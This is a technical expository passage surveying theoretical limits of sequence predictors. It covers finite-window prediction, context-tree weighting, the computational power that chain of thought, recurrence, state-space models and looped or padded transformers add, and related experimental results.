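The binary Champernowne sequence writes out the whole numbers in order, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and joins them up:

$$1\,10\,11\,100\,101\,110\,111\,1000\ldots$$

A program of a few lines prints the sequence, so M's total loss on it never exceeds a constant, about the length of that program.

In the long run, every block of m bits appears equally often. The numbers with b bits all start with 1, and their other b − 1 bits run through every combination exactly once. A block that lies wholly within those other bits therefore takes each of its $2^m$ values equally often. Only m out of every b starting positions give a block that touches a leading 1, and this fraction shrinks to zero as the numbers get longer. (Stopping partway through the b-bit numbers biases only a few of the top bits.)

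Now take any predictor with a fixed window of k bits. It gives the next 1 some probability q that depends only on the window. Since all blocks of k + 1 bits are equally common, each window precedes a 0 as often as a 1, and the average loss after that window is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2 q - \tfrac12 \log_2(1-q) \ge 1.$$

The best choice is q = 1/2 for every window. The predictor's long-run average loss is therefore at least 1 bit per symbol, no better than guessing, even though the sequence is deterministic.

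The failure comes extremely late, though. While the numbers have at most k/2 bits, the window is long enough for two of them, and a predictor can look for a split at which the second number continues from the first. Adding 1 is easy, because a bit flips only if all the lower bits are 1, and a constant-depth circuit can check that and try all the splits side by side. The window is therefore good for about $2^{k/2}$ numbers. (Some splits will be ambiguous, and a predictor that wants a third number to settle them gets to about $2^{k/3}$.)

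With k = 100 this comes to about 10¹⁵ numbers, or 5 × 10¹⁶ bits, which would take almost two years to print at a billion bits per second. If GPT-3 read one bit per token, its window would be long enough for about $10^{308}$ numbers. Eventually the numbers have more than k bits, and the model can no longer copy the matching bit of the previous number because it lies outside the window. The theorem is therefore correct about the limit but irrelevant to any sequence that a computer could actually print, and a model that fails on the first thousand numbers must fail for some other reason.

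### Predicting as well as the restriction allows

A window is only one way to use a finite memory. A finite-state machine can keep any summary of the past that fits into S states, such as whether it is halfway through a pair of ones. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) shows that, on any sequence, the average log loss of the best S-state machine is at most log₂ S/(k + 1) bits per symbol below that of the best order-k predictor. This bound shrinks to zero as k grows. For example, a machine with a million bits of memory can beat a window of 100 million bits by no more than 0.01 bits per symbol. On the Champernowne sequence, the average loss of the best order-k predictor approaches 1 bit per symbol for every k, so the same is true of the best S-state machine for every S.

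Feder and colleagues mostly count wrong guesses rather than bits. They define the finite-state predictability of a sequence as the lowest long-run fraction of errors that any finite-state predictor can reach, even one chosen after seeing the whole sequence. They construct a single predictor that reaches this fraction on every binary sequence. It counts which symbols have followed each context of length k, and it increases k roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of symbols seen, because a faster increase would leave too few examples of each context.

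A second version builds its contexts with the parsing rule of Lempel–Ziv compression, which cuts a sequence into the shortest phrases not seen before. For example, it splits 00101010100 into 0, 01, 010, 1 and 0100. Both versions need memory that grows without limit. Meron and Feder's *Optimal finite state universal coding of individual sequences* studies the harder case in which the universal predictor itself has a fixed number of states, which is closer to a frozen transformer's situation.

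Context-tree weighting is a more practical method that closely resembles M on a small scale. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) considers sources whose next symbol depends on a variable number of preceding symbols, up to D. For example, a source with three contexts might produce a 1 with probability 0.1 if the last symbol was 1, 0.3 if the last two were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. The contexts form the leaves of a binary tree. With D = 10 there are about $10^{181}$ possible trees, and the method averages over all of them.

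A recursion makes this feasible. For each context s, the predictor stores the numbers of zeros and ones that have followed it, $a_s$ and $b_s$. Let $P_e(a_s,b_s)$ be the probability that a rule much like Laplace's, with next-1 probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), gives to those symbols. The weighted probability at s is

$$P_w^{s} = \tfrac12 P_e(a_s,b_s) + \tfrac12 P_w^{0s}P_w^{1s},$$

and at depth D it is just $P_e$. The first term covers the possibility that the source looks back no further than s, and the second covers the possibility that the symbol before s matters as well. Each new symbol changes only the D + 1 nodes on one path, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the data.

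The two halves in the formula act like coin flips that decide, at each node, whether the tree stops or splits. A tree that takes Γ flips to specify gets a weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$, just as a program of Γ bits does in M. For a tree with m contexts and a sequence of n ≥ m symbols, the regret is at most

$$\Gamma + m\left(\tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac{n}{m} + 1\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

The three-context source with D = 3 takes five flips, so over a million symbols the bound is 5 bits for the tree plus 30.5 for the three unknown probabilities. If a predictor always used all eight contexts of length three, its bound would be about 76 bits for the probabilities alone. The bound holds for every individual sequence, but it grows with log n because the probabilities can be any real numbers. M's regret stays bounded on every such source whose probabilities are computable.

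The distribution of each symbol depends on at most the previous D symbols, but the predictor's counts cover the entire history. A frozen transformer has to recompute its counts from its window before every prediction, unless the surrounding system stores old counts. On the three-context source, a window of 1,000 symbols adds roughly 0.002 bits of loss per symbol for as long as the sequence lasts, about three times as much as for the coin.

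### What transformers learn about Markov sources

Transformers can carry out much of this counting. Attention can find earlier occurrences of the current context and average the tokens that came next, which estimates what usually follows. Researchers call such a circuit an induction head. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues, 2025) proves that two layers can represent an induction head for a Markov chain of any order. When the order varies, the model must also determine how many previous tokens to use. *Transformers Learn to Compress Variable-Order Markov Chains In-Context* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) constructs a transformer with D + 2 layers that closely imitates context-tree weighting. In the later version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues report that trained single-layer transformers fail at the task.

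In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya et al. trained networks on the output of a universal machine and on random tree sources. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) reports that both transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, reached the loss of context-tree weighting on the tree sources.

Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences that each came from a newly drawn source, and compared them with a Bayesian predictor that knows the family of sources but not which source produced the sequence. No predictor without that knowledge can have a lower expected loss. In the hardest case, each of 16 labels stood for a pair of hidden coordinates that evolved independently, and the assignment of labels changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer models had an excess loss of about 0.14 bits per token over a predictor that knew the source,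 which was no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for the optimal Bayesian predictor.

In another test, Feder and Urbanke secretly permuted the labels of a source whose pairing the model had learned in training. After 1,024 tokens, the excess was 2.309 bits for the transformer and 2.299 for the Bayesian predictor. The Bayesian predictor's predicted limit with unlimited data was 2.237 bits. A longer window would have helped little, because neither predictor gave any weight to the kind of source that generated the data. The models had at most 26 million parameters and the alphabets at most 64 symbols. Feder and Urbanke also caution that equal losses do not prove that a transformer computes a Bayesian posterior.

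Language models trained on ordinary text can also learn Markov chains from their context windows. Zekri and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on sequences of states written as numbers. Gemma 2B estimated the transition probabilities of a random three-state chain about as well as plain counting did, and those of a 700-state chain clearly better. The larger chain was a random walk in which neighbouring states behave alike. Plain counting ignores this similarity, so Gemma's advantage probably comes from a prior that suits this kind of source.

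### Longer windows on real text

No one knows the true conditional entropies of real text, so researchers measure how a model's loss falls as its context grows. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that the loss keeps falling at long context lengths. If dependencies in English had some maximum range, the loss would stop falling beyond it. The paper also tracks a 1.7-billion-parameter model during training and finds that later training lowers the loss more at long context lengths than at short ones. The model therefore gains part of the benefit of a long window only slowly, as it trains.

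*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that the conditional entropy approaches its limit as a power of the context length. The extra loss from a finite window would then fall by the same factor each time the window doubles. If the exponent were 1/2, halving the extra loss would take a window four times as long. With any exponent of 1 or less, the extra losses $c_0 + c_1 + \dots$ would sum to infinity, so the past of a text would carry unlimited information about its future and the I/ℓ bound would be infinite and therefore useless.

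*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives an explanation for the slow decline that is similar to the one for the coin of unknown bias. It treats the preceding tokens as data about hidden variables that govern the whole text. The model fits the measurements, but it fits them equally well with a wide range of coefficients. The measurements also have noise of about 0.02 bits per character at long context lengths.

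Noise of that size can hide the effect of distant text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on something far back, such as a name in the first chapter, and the loss on that token is 5 bits higher when the model can't use it. The average loss then rises by 0.005 bits per token, or little more than 0.001 bits per character. A flat curve is therefore compatible both with a model that ignores most of its window and with one that uses distant text correctly on the few occasions when it matters. Sharan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their theorem. Because average error rewards predictors that do well on the many easy symbols, they suggest scoring a model only at chosen points, as question-answering tests do.

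## Does writing out intermediate steps remove the limit on computation?

Before giving an answer or a prediction, a model can write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, into its context window, where later forward passes can read them. Each pass still has a fixed depth, but it can't start until the previous pass has produced its token, so a chain of t tokens puts t passes in sequence. The last layer of one pass is linked to the first layer of the next only by that token, which carries at most about 16 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000. A proof that chain of thought adds computing power therefore has to show how a long computation can run through such a narrow channel.

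### One step of a Turing machine

Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that carries out one step of a Turing machine for every token it writes. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved, but not the whole tape, which may be thousands of cells long. To write the next token, the model needs the current state, the position of the head and the symbol under it.

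The state is in the latest token. The head's position is the sum of all the moves so far, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. Attention averages the moves instead of adding them, so it yields this sum divided by the number of moves. Suppose a machine starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. Its fourth step starts at cell 1, which it last wrote to in its second step. The average move is 1 at the start of the second step and 1/3 at the start of the fourth, so the model has to map both numbers to cell 1.

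It does so by also computing 1 divided by the number of moves. This gives the pair (1/3, 1/3) for the fourth step and (1, 1) for the second. The pairs point in the same direction, so scaling them to the same length makes them identical. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can do the scaling:

$$\phi(x,y) = \frac{(x,\;y,\;-x,\;-y)}{\sqrt{2(x^2+y^2)}}.$$

Both pairs become (½, ½, −½, −½), and the dot product of the two results is 1. The third step started at cell 2 with the pair (1, ½), and the dot product of its result with the others is only about 0.95. An attention head that keeps only the highest score therefore finds the steps that started at the current cell. An extra term gives later steps a higher score, so the head returns the symbol that the machine wrote there most recently. A cell that no earlier step visited is blank. The input has its own tape, which the model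 reads in a similar way. A feed-forward network then looks up the state and the symbol in the machine's table of rules and outputs the next token.

A computation of t steps takes t tokens, plus the tokens for the output. The context window has to hold the input and the whole chain of tokens, and the numerical precision has to grow with the logarithm of their combined length.

### What each number of steps adds

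Merrill and Sabharwal also give upper bounds on what a chain can compute. An ordinary computer can simulate it in time roughly proportional to (n + t)², because each of the n + t passes compares its token with all the earlier ones. If the computer stores only the tokens and recomputes everything else, it needs memory proportional to t + log n. Later work tightened the bound for short chains, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the current results.

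| Steps for an input of length n | Enough for | No more than |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | No known problem beyond a single pass | TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language; every problem that a Turing machine solves in linear time | Problems solvable in roughly n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Every problem in P | P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute | The same |

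For logarithmically many steps, Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only that the transformer stays within L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) with tightening this bound to TC0. Li and colleagues also showed that with constant precision the transformer stays within AC0. A counting argument explains why such short chains add so little. For an input of a million tokens, a logarithmic number of steps is about 20. If the model chooses between two tokens at each step, it can write only about a million different texts. A circuit of polynomial size can therefore contain a separate part for each text, which checks at every position whether the model would have written that token. The checks run in parallel, so the depth stays constant. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs its answer.

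A regular language is a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. One example is the set of sequences of permutations of five objects whose product is the identity, which a transformer probably cannot recognise in a single pass. With about n² intermediate steps, a transformer can search a directed graph for a path between two points.

According to Merrill and Sabharwal, transformers that take polynomially many steps are the first type of transformer shown to match a standard complexity class, P, exactly. They add that running a large model for that many passes is probably impractical. The advantage over a single pass is also still a conjecture, because no one has proved that TC0 and P are different.

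### The window as a queue

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the window grows with the running time of the computation, which is wasteful for a program that runs for a long time in little memory. For example, to check whether a formula with 50 variables can be true, a program can try all $2^{50}$ assignments in turn, reusing the same few memory cells.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that the context window needs to grow only with the memory the computation uses, while the number of parameters and the precision stay constant. In their construction, the transformer simulates a Post machine, which is a finite-state machine with a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back.

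The queue can store a Turing machine's tape as a loop, with the current cell at the front. When the Turing machine changes a symbol and moves right, the Post machine removes the old symbol and adds the new one at the back, which leaves the next cell at the front. Moving left is slow because the Post machine has to move almost every cell from the front to the back before the required cell reaches the front.

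A context window works in much the same way, since each new token enters at one end and pushes the oldest token out at the other. In Li and Wang's construction, which needs only one layer with one attention head, every token contains a tape symbol and a state. The position code gives the oldest token in the window a score of 2, the newest a score of 1 and every other token 0. Attention keeps only the highest score, so it reads the oldest symbol, while the newest token supplies the state. A feed-forward network then applies the Post machine's rule and outputs the next symbol and state.

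Let WINDOW[s(n)] be the yes-or-no problems that a transformer of constant size can solve with a window proportional to s(n) and as many written steps as it likes. Let SPACE[s(n)] be those that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n). Li and Wang's theorem is that, whenever s(n) is at least n,

$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)] = \mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)].$$

The Post machine shows that a model with a window of s(n) tokens can compute whatever a Turing machine can compute with the same amount of memory. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the model by storing the latest s(n) tokens, computing the next one, erasing its working and dropping the oldest token.

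With polynomial windows, constant-size transformers can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE. This is provably more than they can solve in a single pass, which is limited to uniform TC0, a strictly smaller class. The theorem describes a family of transformers whose window and position code change for longer inputs, while all other parameters stay the same. Li and Wang remark that such a transformer could run Levin's universal search, which solves any search problem as fast as the best algorithm for it, up to a constant factor.

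The construction takes up to about t(n) × s(n) written steps. A computation of a million steps on a thousand cells could need a billion tokens. In a follow-up, Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, cut the cost by using many queues of different sizes. The cells near the head sit in small queues that come round quickly, and the large queues hold distant cells that the machine rarely needs. For a machine with k tapes, the number of written steps is proportional to

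$$t(n)\cdot s(n)^{6k/K},$$

where K is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. GPT-3 has 96 of each, so K is 9,216 and the exponent for a two-tape machine is about 0.001. The bound leaves out a constant factor, however, so it doesn't give an actual number of tokens.

### Softmax attention and rounded numbers

These constructions use attention that selects only the highest-scoring position, whereas real transformers use softmax and round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer. Rounding can break the scaling trick for finding a tape cell. Near cell 100, the right cell scores 1 and its neighbour scores about 0.999999995. Even 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1, so both scores round to 1.

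In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) avoid such close scores by writing positions in binary, with one bit per coordinate, and starting from a transformer in which nearly every internal value is −1, 0 or 1. The best attention score is then clearly higher than the next. If softmax and rounding shift a value by up to 1/4, a small feed-forward network moves it back to the nearest of the three. They calculate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. But the network's depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the running time, partly because the model finds the latest visit to a cell by binary search, which uses layers in sequence.

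According to Brösamle and Eckstein, only Jiang and colleagues (2026) have shown that softmax transformers with fixed weights can simulate every Turing machine, and the chain of thought in their construction grows exponentially with the machine's running time.

Brösamle and Eckstein also analyse a chain of thought with summaries. The model periodically writes down the tape, the state and the head positions, then continues with only this summary in its context. If it writes a summary of s cells about every s steps, the context stays proportional to s and the total number of tokens to t. Summarising after every step would take about t × s tokens, as the single queue does.

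The theory was tested by training small transformers to imitate a backtracking search on difficult Sudoku puzzles. With summaries, six layers were enough. Without them, a model of the same size, trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens, did badly on the longer ones. Adding two layers fixed this, but using 32-bit arithmetic did not. This agrees with the theorem, in which the size of the network has to grow, rather than with earlier constructions, in which the precision has to grow. However, the evidence comes from a single task. A larger model with summaries, trained on puzzles that need at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which needs between one and nine million tokens.

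Writing more tokens doesn't help every transformer. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read the input with one network and write with another, using fixed precision and no position code. If such a model never stops writing, its output eventually repeats in a loop that contains each token at most once. These models can recognise only properties that depend on how often each token occurs, counted up to some fixed maximum. For example, they can tell whether the input contains exactly five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's. Li and Wang's transformer also has fixed precision, but its position code lets it pick out the oldest token in its window.

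### Predicting with hidden reasoning

Most of these theorems are about yes-or-no problems, but a predictor assigns probabilities to strings. In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) call a direct comparison of the two a category error. A predictor also has to reason between the observed symbols, in tokens that don't count as part of the sequence.

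If the model always writes its most probable token, it produces one reasoning text for each history. That text can end with the next symbol's probability written in binary, which the model then uses for its prediction. With polynomially many hidden reasoning tokens per symbol, such a model can match, up to rounding, any source whose next-symbol probabilities a machine can compute in polynomial time.

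Language models usually sample their tokens, however, so the reasoning differs from run to run and so does the prediction. If the model starts its reasoning afresh after the observed symbols x, its overall probability for the next symbol a is an average over all reasoning texts r:

$$q(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r).$$

Nowak and colleagues similarly define the probability of a whole visible string as the total probability of all the texts that leave this string once the reasoning is deleted. They prove that transformers with chain of thought can represent exactly the distributions that probabilistic Turing machines, which choose their steps at random, can generate. The proof allows unlimited hidden steps per visible symbol, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. They do not claim that training would find such a model.

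A universal machine fed with coin flips is a probabilistic Turing machine. By the same kind of construction, a transformer could write the coin flips and the machine's steps as hidden text and print only the machine's output. The probability that the visible text begins with a string x would then be M(x), so the transformer would be sampling from Solomonoff's prior, even though no machine can compute the prior's probabilities.

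Using such a model as a predictor requires its average probability over all possible reasoning texts. The usual estimate comes from sampling several texts and averaging the probabilities they lead to. Suppose half of the texts lead to a probability of 0.9 for the symbol that occurs, and the other half lead to 0.1. The average is 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. A predictor that relies on a single text loses either 0.15 or 3.3 bits, about 1.74 on average.

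The difference can be much larger. The forum post *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* describes a way to print a random prime number one digit at a time. Before each digit, the model fills in the remaining digits at random until the whole number is prime, then gives that prime's next digit a probability of 1. For a 100-digit prime, the first digit takes about 230 attempts. This method generates primes with exactly the right frequencies. But if we use a single run to predict a middle digit of some other prime, it gives the right digit a probability of zero about nine times in ten, which makes the log loss infinite. If we instead count the digits from 100 runs and add one to each digit's count to avoid zeros, the average excess loss is about 0.06 bits. If each run takes 1,000 hidden tokens, this requires 100,000 forward passes per digit.

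The loss also depends on whether the predictor keeps its earlier reasoning. Suppose half of the reasoning texts identify a sequence as the digits of π and predict the next digit with certainty, while the others give every digit a probability of 1/10. If the predictor starts afresh for each digit, it gives the right digit a probability of 0.55 and loses 0.86 bits per digit forever. If it instead continues each text and weights it by the probability that text gave to the digits so far, the texts that identify π count ten times as much as the others after one digit and a hundred times as much after two. The total loss then never exceeds 1 bit, just as in a Bayesian mixture that gives the right hypothesis a weight of 1/2.

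The corresponding formula averages over all the hidden text so far, given everything observed. *Improving Sequential Latent Variable Models with Autoregressive Flows* (2020) describes this calculation as typically intractable for models with hidden variables, which therefore rely on approximations. One is to train a second model to propose hidden values that fit the observed data.

Sampling works badly when only a few reasoning texts fit the data. A model can perfectly imitate the earlier source, which prints the output of a cryptographic generator and then its 1,000-bit seed, by writing a random seed as hidden text and running the generator. But to predict a string that someone else produced, it would have to find their seed among $2^{1000}$ possibilities. Lin and colleagues describe this scoring problem for models with hidden variables. The transformer that samples from Solomonoff's prior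 has it too. If the data come from a 200-bit program, only about one run in $2^{200}$ would write that program.

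## Does recurrence or repeated layers remove the limit?

A chain of thought puts forward passes in sequence, but only one token links each pass to the next. A network can also feed its activations back into itself, either from one token to the next, as in a recurrent network, or by running the same layers several times over the same tokens, as in a looped transformer. Either method can remove the limit on depth, although some popular recurrent designs don't. Neither makes a network universal if its memory is fixed.

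### Two stacks in two numbers

To prove that recurrent networks can emulate any Turing machine, Siegelmann and Sontag replaced the machine's tape with two stacks. A stack is a list that a machine can read, extend and shorten only at the top. The left stack holds the cells to the left of the head, and the right stack holds the current cell and everything to its right. To move the head right, the machine moves the top symbol from the right stack to the left one.

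The network stores each stack as a single number q between 0 and 1. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general formula for this. One choice of its constants gives a base-4 code with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1:

$$q = \sum_i \frac{2a_i + 1}{4^i},$$

where $a_1$ is the top symbol. An empty stack is 0, and a stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Let σ(x) equal x between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. The network reads the top symbol as σ(4q − 2), which is σ(1.25) = 1 for this stack. It removes a top symbol a by computing 4q − (2a + 1), which leaves 1/4, the code for a single 0. To add a symbol a, it computes q/4 + (2a + 1)/4. In the version that *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes, each stack needs three neurons: one for its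 contents, one for the top symbol and one that tests whether the stack is empty.

The code skips the digits 0 and 2 to leave gaps between encoded values. A stack with 0 on top always has q below 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has q of at least 3/4, so σ can separate the two cases exactly. In ordinary binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close, and no function with a fixed slope can separate them.

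Each symbol takes two bits, so a 16-bit number holds only eight symbols. The proof needs unlimited precision and unlimited steps between symbols. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that recurrent language models have neither in practice.

A network with N neurons of b bits each is a finite-state machine, because it has at most $2^{Nb}$ configurations and its next configuration depends only on the current one and the next input symbol. According to *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Korsky and colleagues proved that finite-precision recurrent networks of a common type are exactly as powerful as finite-state machines. Such a network therefore does no better than guessing on the Champernowne sequence in the long run.

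But a finite-state machine can do things that a single forward pass probably can't. With 120 states, it can keep the running product of any number of permutations of five objects, which a fixed-depth transformer cannot do for all lengths unless TC0 equals NC1. However, a standard recurrent network is slow to train because it has to finish each step before it starts the next, which makes training hard to parallelize.

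### State-space models

State-space models are recurrent networks designed to avoid this delay. They update their state h with a linear rule,

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i,$$

and apply nonlinear functions only between layers. The state after three tokens is then $B_3x_3 + A_3B_2x_2 + A_3A_2B_1x_1$, which a computer can evaluate in parallel once it has the products of the A matrices.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that TC0 circuits can compute these products in two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, so a fixed number of layers of either stays within TC0. S4 uses the same matrix A for every token, so the products are powers of one matrix. Mamba lets A depend on the token but keeps it diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and computing the products only requires multiplying ordinary numbers. An earlier proof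 that such models can simulate any recurrent network had assumed infinitely many layers.

The limit applies to some familiar tasks. Merrill and colleagues prove that tracking the position in a chess game is as hard as multiplying permutations of five objects if the record gives only the start and end square of each move. In their proof, they swap two black pieces in twelve moves while White moves a piece back and forth. The usual notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

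They describe two ways to remove the limit. One is to apply a nonlinear function at every update, which gives an ordinary recurrent network that is again hard to parallelise. The other is to make A a full matrix that depends on the token. The model's state can then be a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current state of a finite-state machine, and each token's matrix moves the 1 to its new place. As with permutations, a computer can multiply the matrices in pairs, in about log₂ n rounds.

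Merrill and colleagues trained models to compute the running product of a sequence of permutations drawn from the 60 even permutations of five objects. A one-layer recurrent network and a one-layer model with full, token-dependent matrices learned the task at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The same happened with a different set of 60 elements whose products TC0 circuits can compute, so the theorem doesn't explain all of their difficulty. Either these architectures cannot express everything in TC0, or training failed to find a constant-depth solution.

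### Negative eigenvalues

Mamba also fails on a much easier task, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A recurrent model can do this with a single number h that stays the same after a 0 and changes to 1 − h after a 1, switching between 0 and 1. This requires multiplying h by −1, but Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1. On a long run of ones, a state with a non-negative multiplier either converges or keeps growing. At finite precision it eventually stops changing, and is then the same for odd and even counts.

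*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extends this argument to models with non-diagonal matrices. In these models, the relevant multipliers are the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which it scales vectors that stay on the same line. The paper proves that no finite-precision linear recurrent network can solve the task if all the eigenvalues of its matrices are real and non-negative, however many layers it has.

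One such network is DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix S that stores values under keys. Multiplying S by a key k reads out the stored value. The update moves this value towards a new value v by a fraction β:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^{\top} = S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

With keys of length 1, the matrix in brackets multiplies the direction of k by 1 − β and leaves perpendicular directions alone. DeltaNet originally kept β between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues let it go up to 2, which extends the eigenvalue to −1. If β is 2 and k is (1, −1)/√2, the matrix becomes

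$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two entries of the state. Any permutation of five objects takes at most four swaps. Counting in threes takes a rotation by 120 degrees, which two reflections can produce but real diagonal matrices cannot. With enough such updates per token and enough layers, these networks can recognise every regular language. However, the number of layers in the proof can grow exponentially with the number of states.

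Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, scaled so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Odd or even | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear recurrence) | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |
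| Mamba, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

Nested brackets need a stack of unlimited depth, so the theorem about regular languages doesn't cover the last column.

On permutations of five objects, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully when each input either swapped two objects or left them all in place. With arbitrary permutations, every model failed completely before length 30. Spreading each permutation over four tokens allowed a five-layer DeltaNet to handle about 50 permutations, which fits the fact that any permutation of five objects can be made with at most four swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) builds this into the architecture by making several updates per token.

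The change made little difference on ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNets with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that the wider range improved predictions on code and mathematics but slightly worsened overall validation loss.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes poor recall as the drawback of replacing attention with a fixed-size state. Grazzi and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 1.3-billion-parameter models in which a transformer scored 66.6 on SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages, while the original DeltaNet scored 49.5 and Mamba scored 41.4. But both recurrent models scored higher than the transformer on the reading test SQuAD.

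### Repeating layers

A looped transformer keeps attention and gains depth by running a block of layers repeatedly. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that about log₂ n repetitions are enough to recognise any regular language on inputs of length n, using the same weights for all lengths. Their proof repeats a block of eight layers, then applies nine final layers.

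The same number of repetitions is enough to determine whether a directed graph of n points contains a path from one given point to another, a problem that is probably outside TC0. After ℓ rounds, the network has recorded for every pair of points whether a path of at most $2^\ell$ steps connects them. The next round doubles this length by checking whether any midpoint joins two such paths. The network checks all midpoints at once, using a separate blank token for each combination of start, midpoint and end. A graph of 100 points therefore takes seven rounds and a million blank tokens.

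An ordinary transformer can do the same on inputs of limited size, because its layers can serve as the repetitions. For regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of n tokens, so 32 layers are enough for up to 64 tokens, and 80 layers for up to 262,144.

They also trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of even permutations of five objects and measured how far each model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. The number of layers d needed for length n closely followed

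$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8,$$

so each doubling of the length took about five more layers. The fitted length is about 23 tokens for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Widening a six-layer model helped far less, since each doubling of the width added only about seven tokens. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to reach 310 tokens. The fits use the best run at each size, so they show what training can achieve rather than what it usually does.

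Looping a transformer's layers adds more computational power per step than written reasoning does. A transformer that writes about log n tokens stays within TC0, but one that repeats its layers log n times probably doesn't. A written token carries about 16 bits to the next pass, while a loop carries the whole vector at every position, which would be about 200,000 bits per position in a model as wide as GPT-3 at 16-bit precision.

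### Padding and looping together

Blank tokens after the input, called padding, give a transformer more positions at which to compute in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens recognise exactly the problems in uniform TC0. The proof turns a TC0 problem into a logical formula about positions in the input. If the formula has k variables and the input has n tokens, $n^k$ padding tokens can hold every combination of the variables' values. Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula for all combinations at once, using attention to count for "there exists", "for all" and "for most pairs".

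Padding widens the computation without deepening it, so it cannot take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC^0. Looping adds depth. Let TC^d be the class that allows circuits a depth proportional to (log n)^d. For d of at least 1, padded transformers that loop about (log n)^d times recognise exactly the languages in uniform TC^d. The union of these classes over all d is NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. A transformer that writes out polynomially many intermediate steps can solve every problem in P, which most theorists believe is larger than NC, but it has to write those steps one after another.

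Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that padding makes these results much less sensitive to the details of the model. Softmax and hard attention give the same complexity classes, and precision beyond logarithmic adds no expressive power. If each number has a constant number of bits and the vectors are wide enough to identify every position, looped transformers reach AC^d, which is TC^d without majority gates. Since TC^d lies within AC^(d+1), an extra factor of log n in depth makes up for the lower precision.

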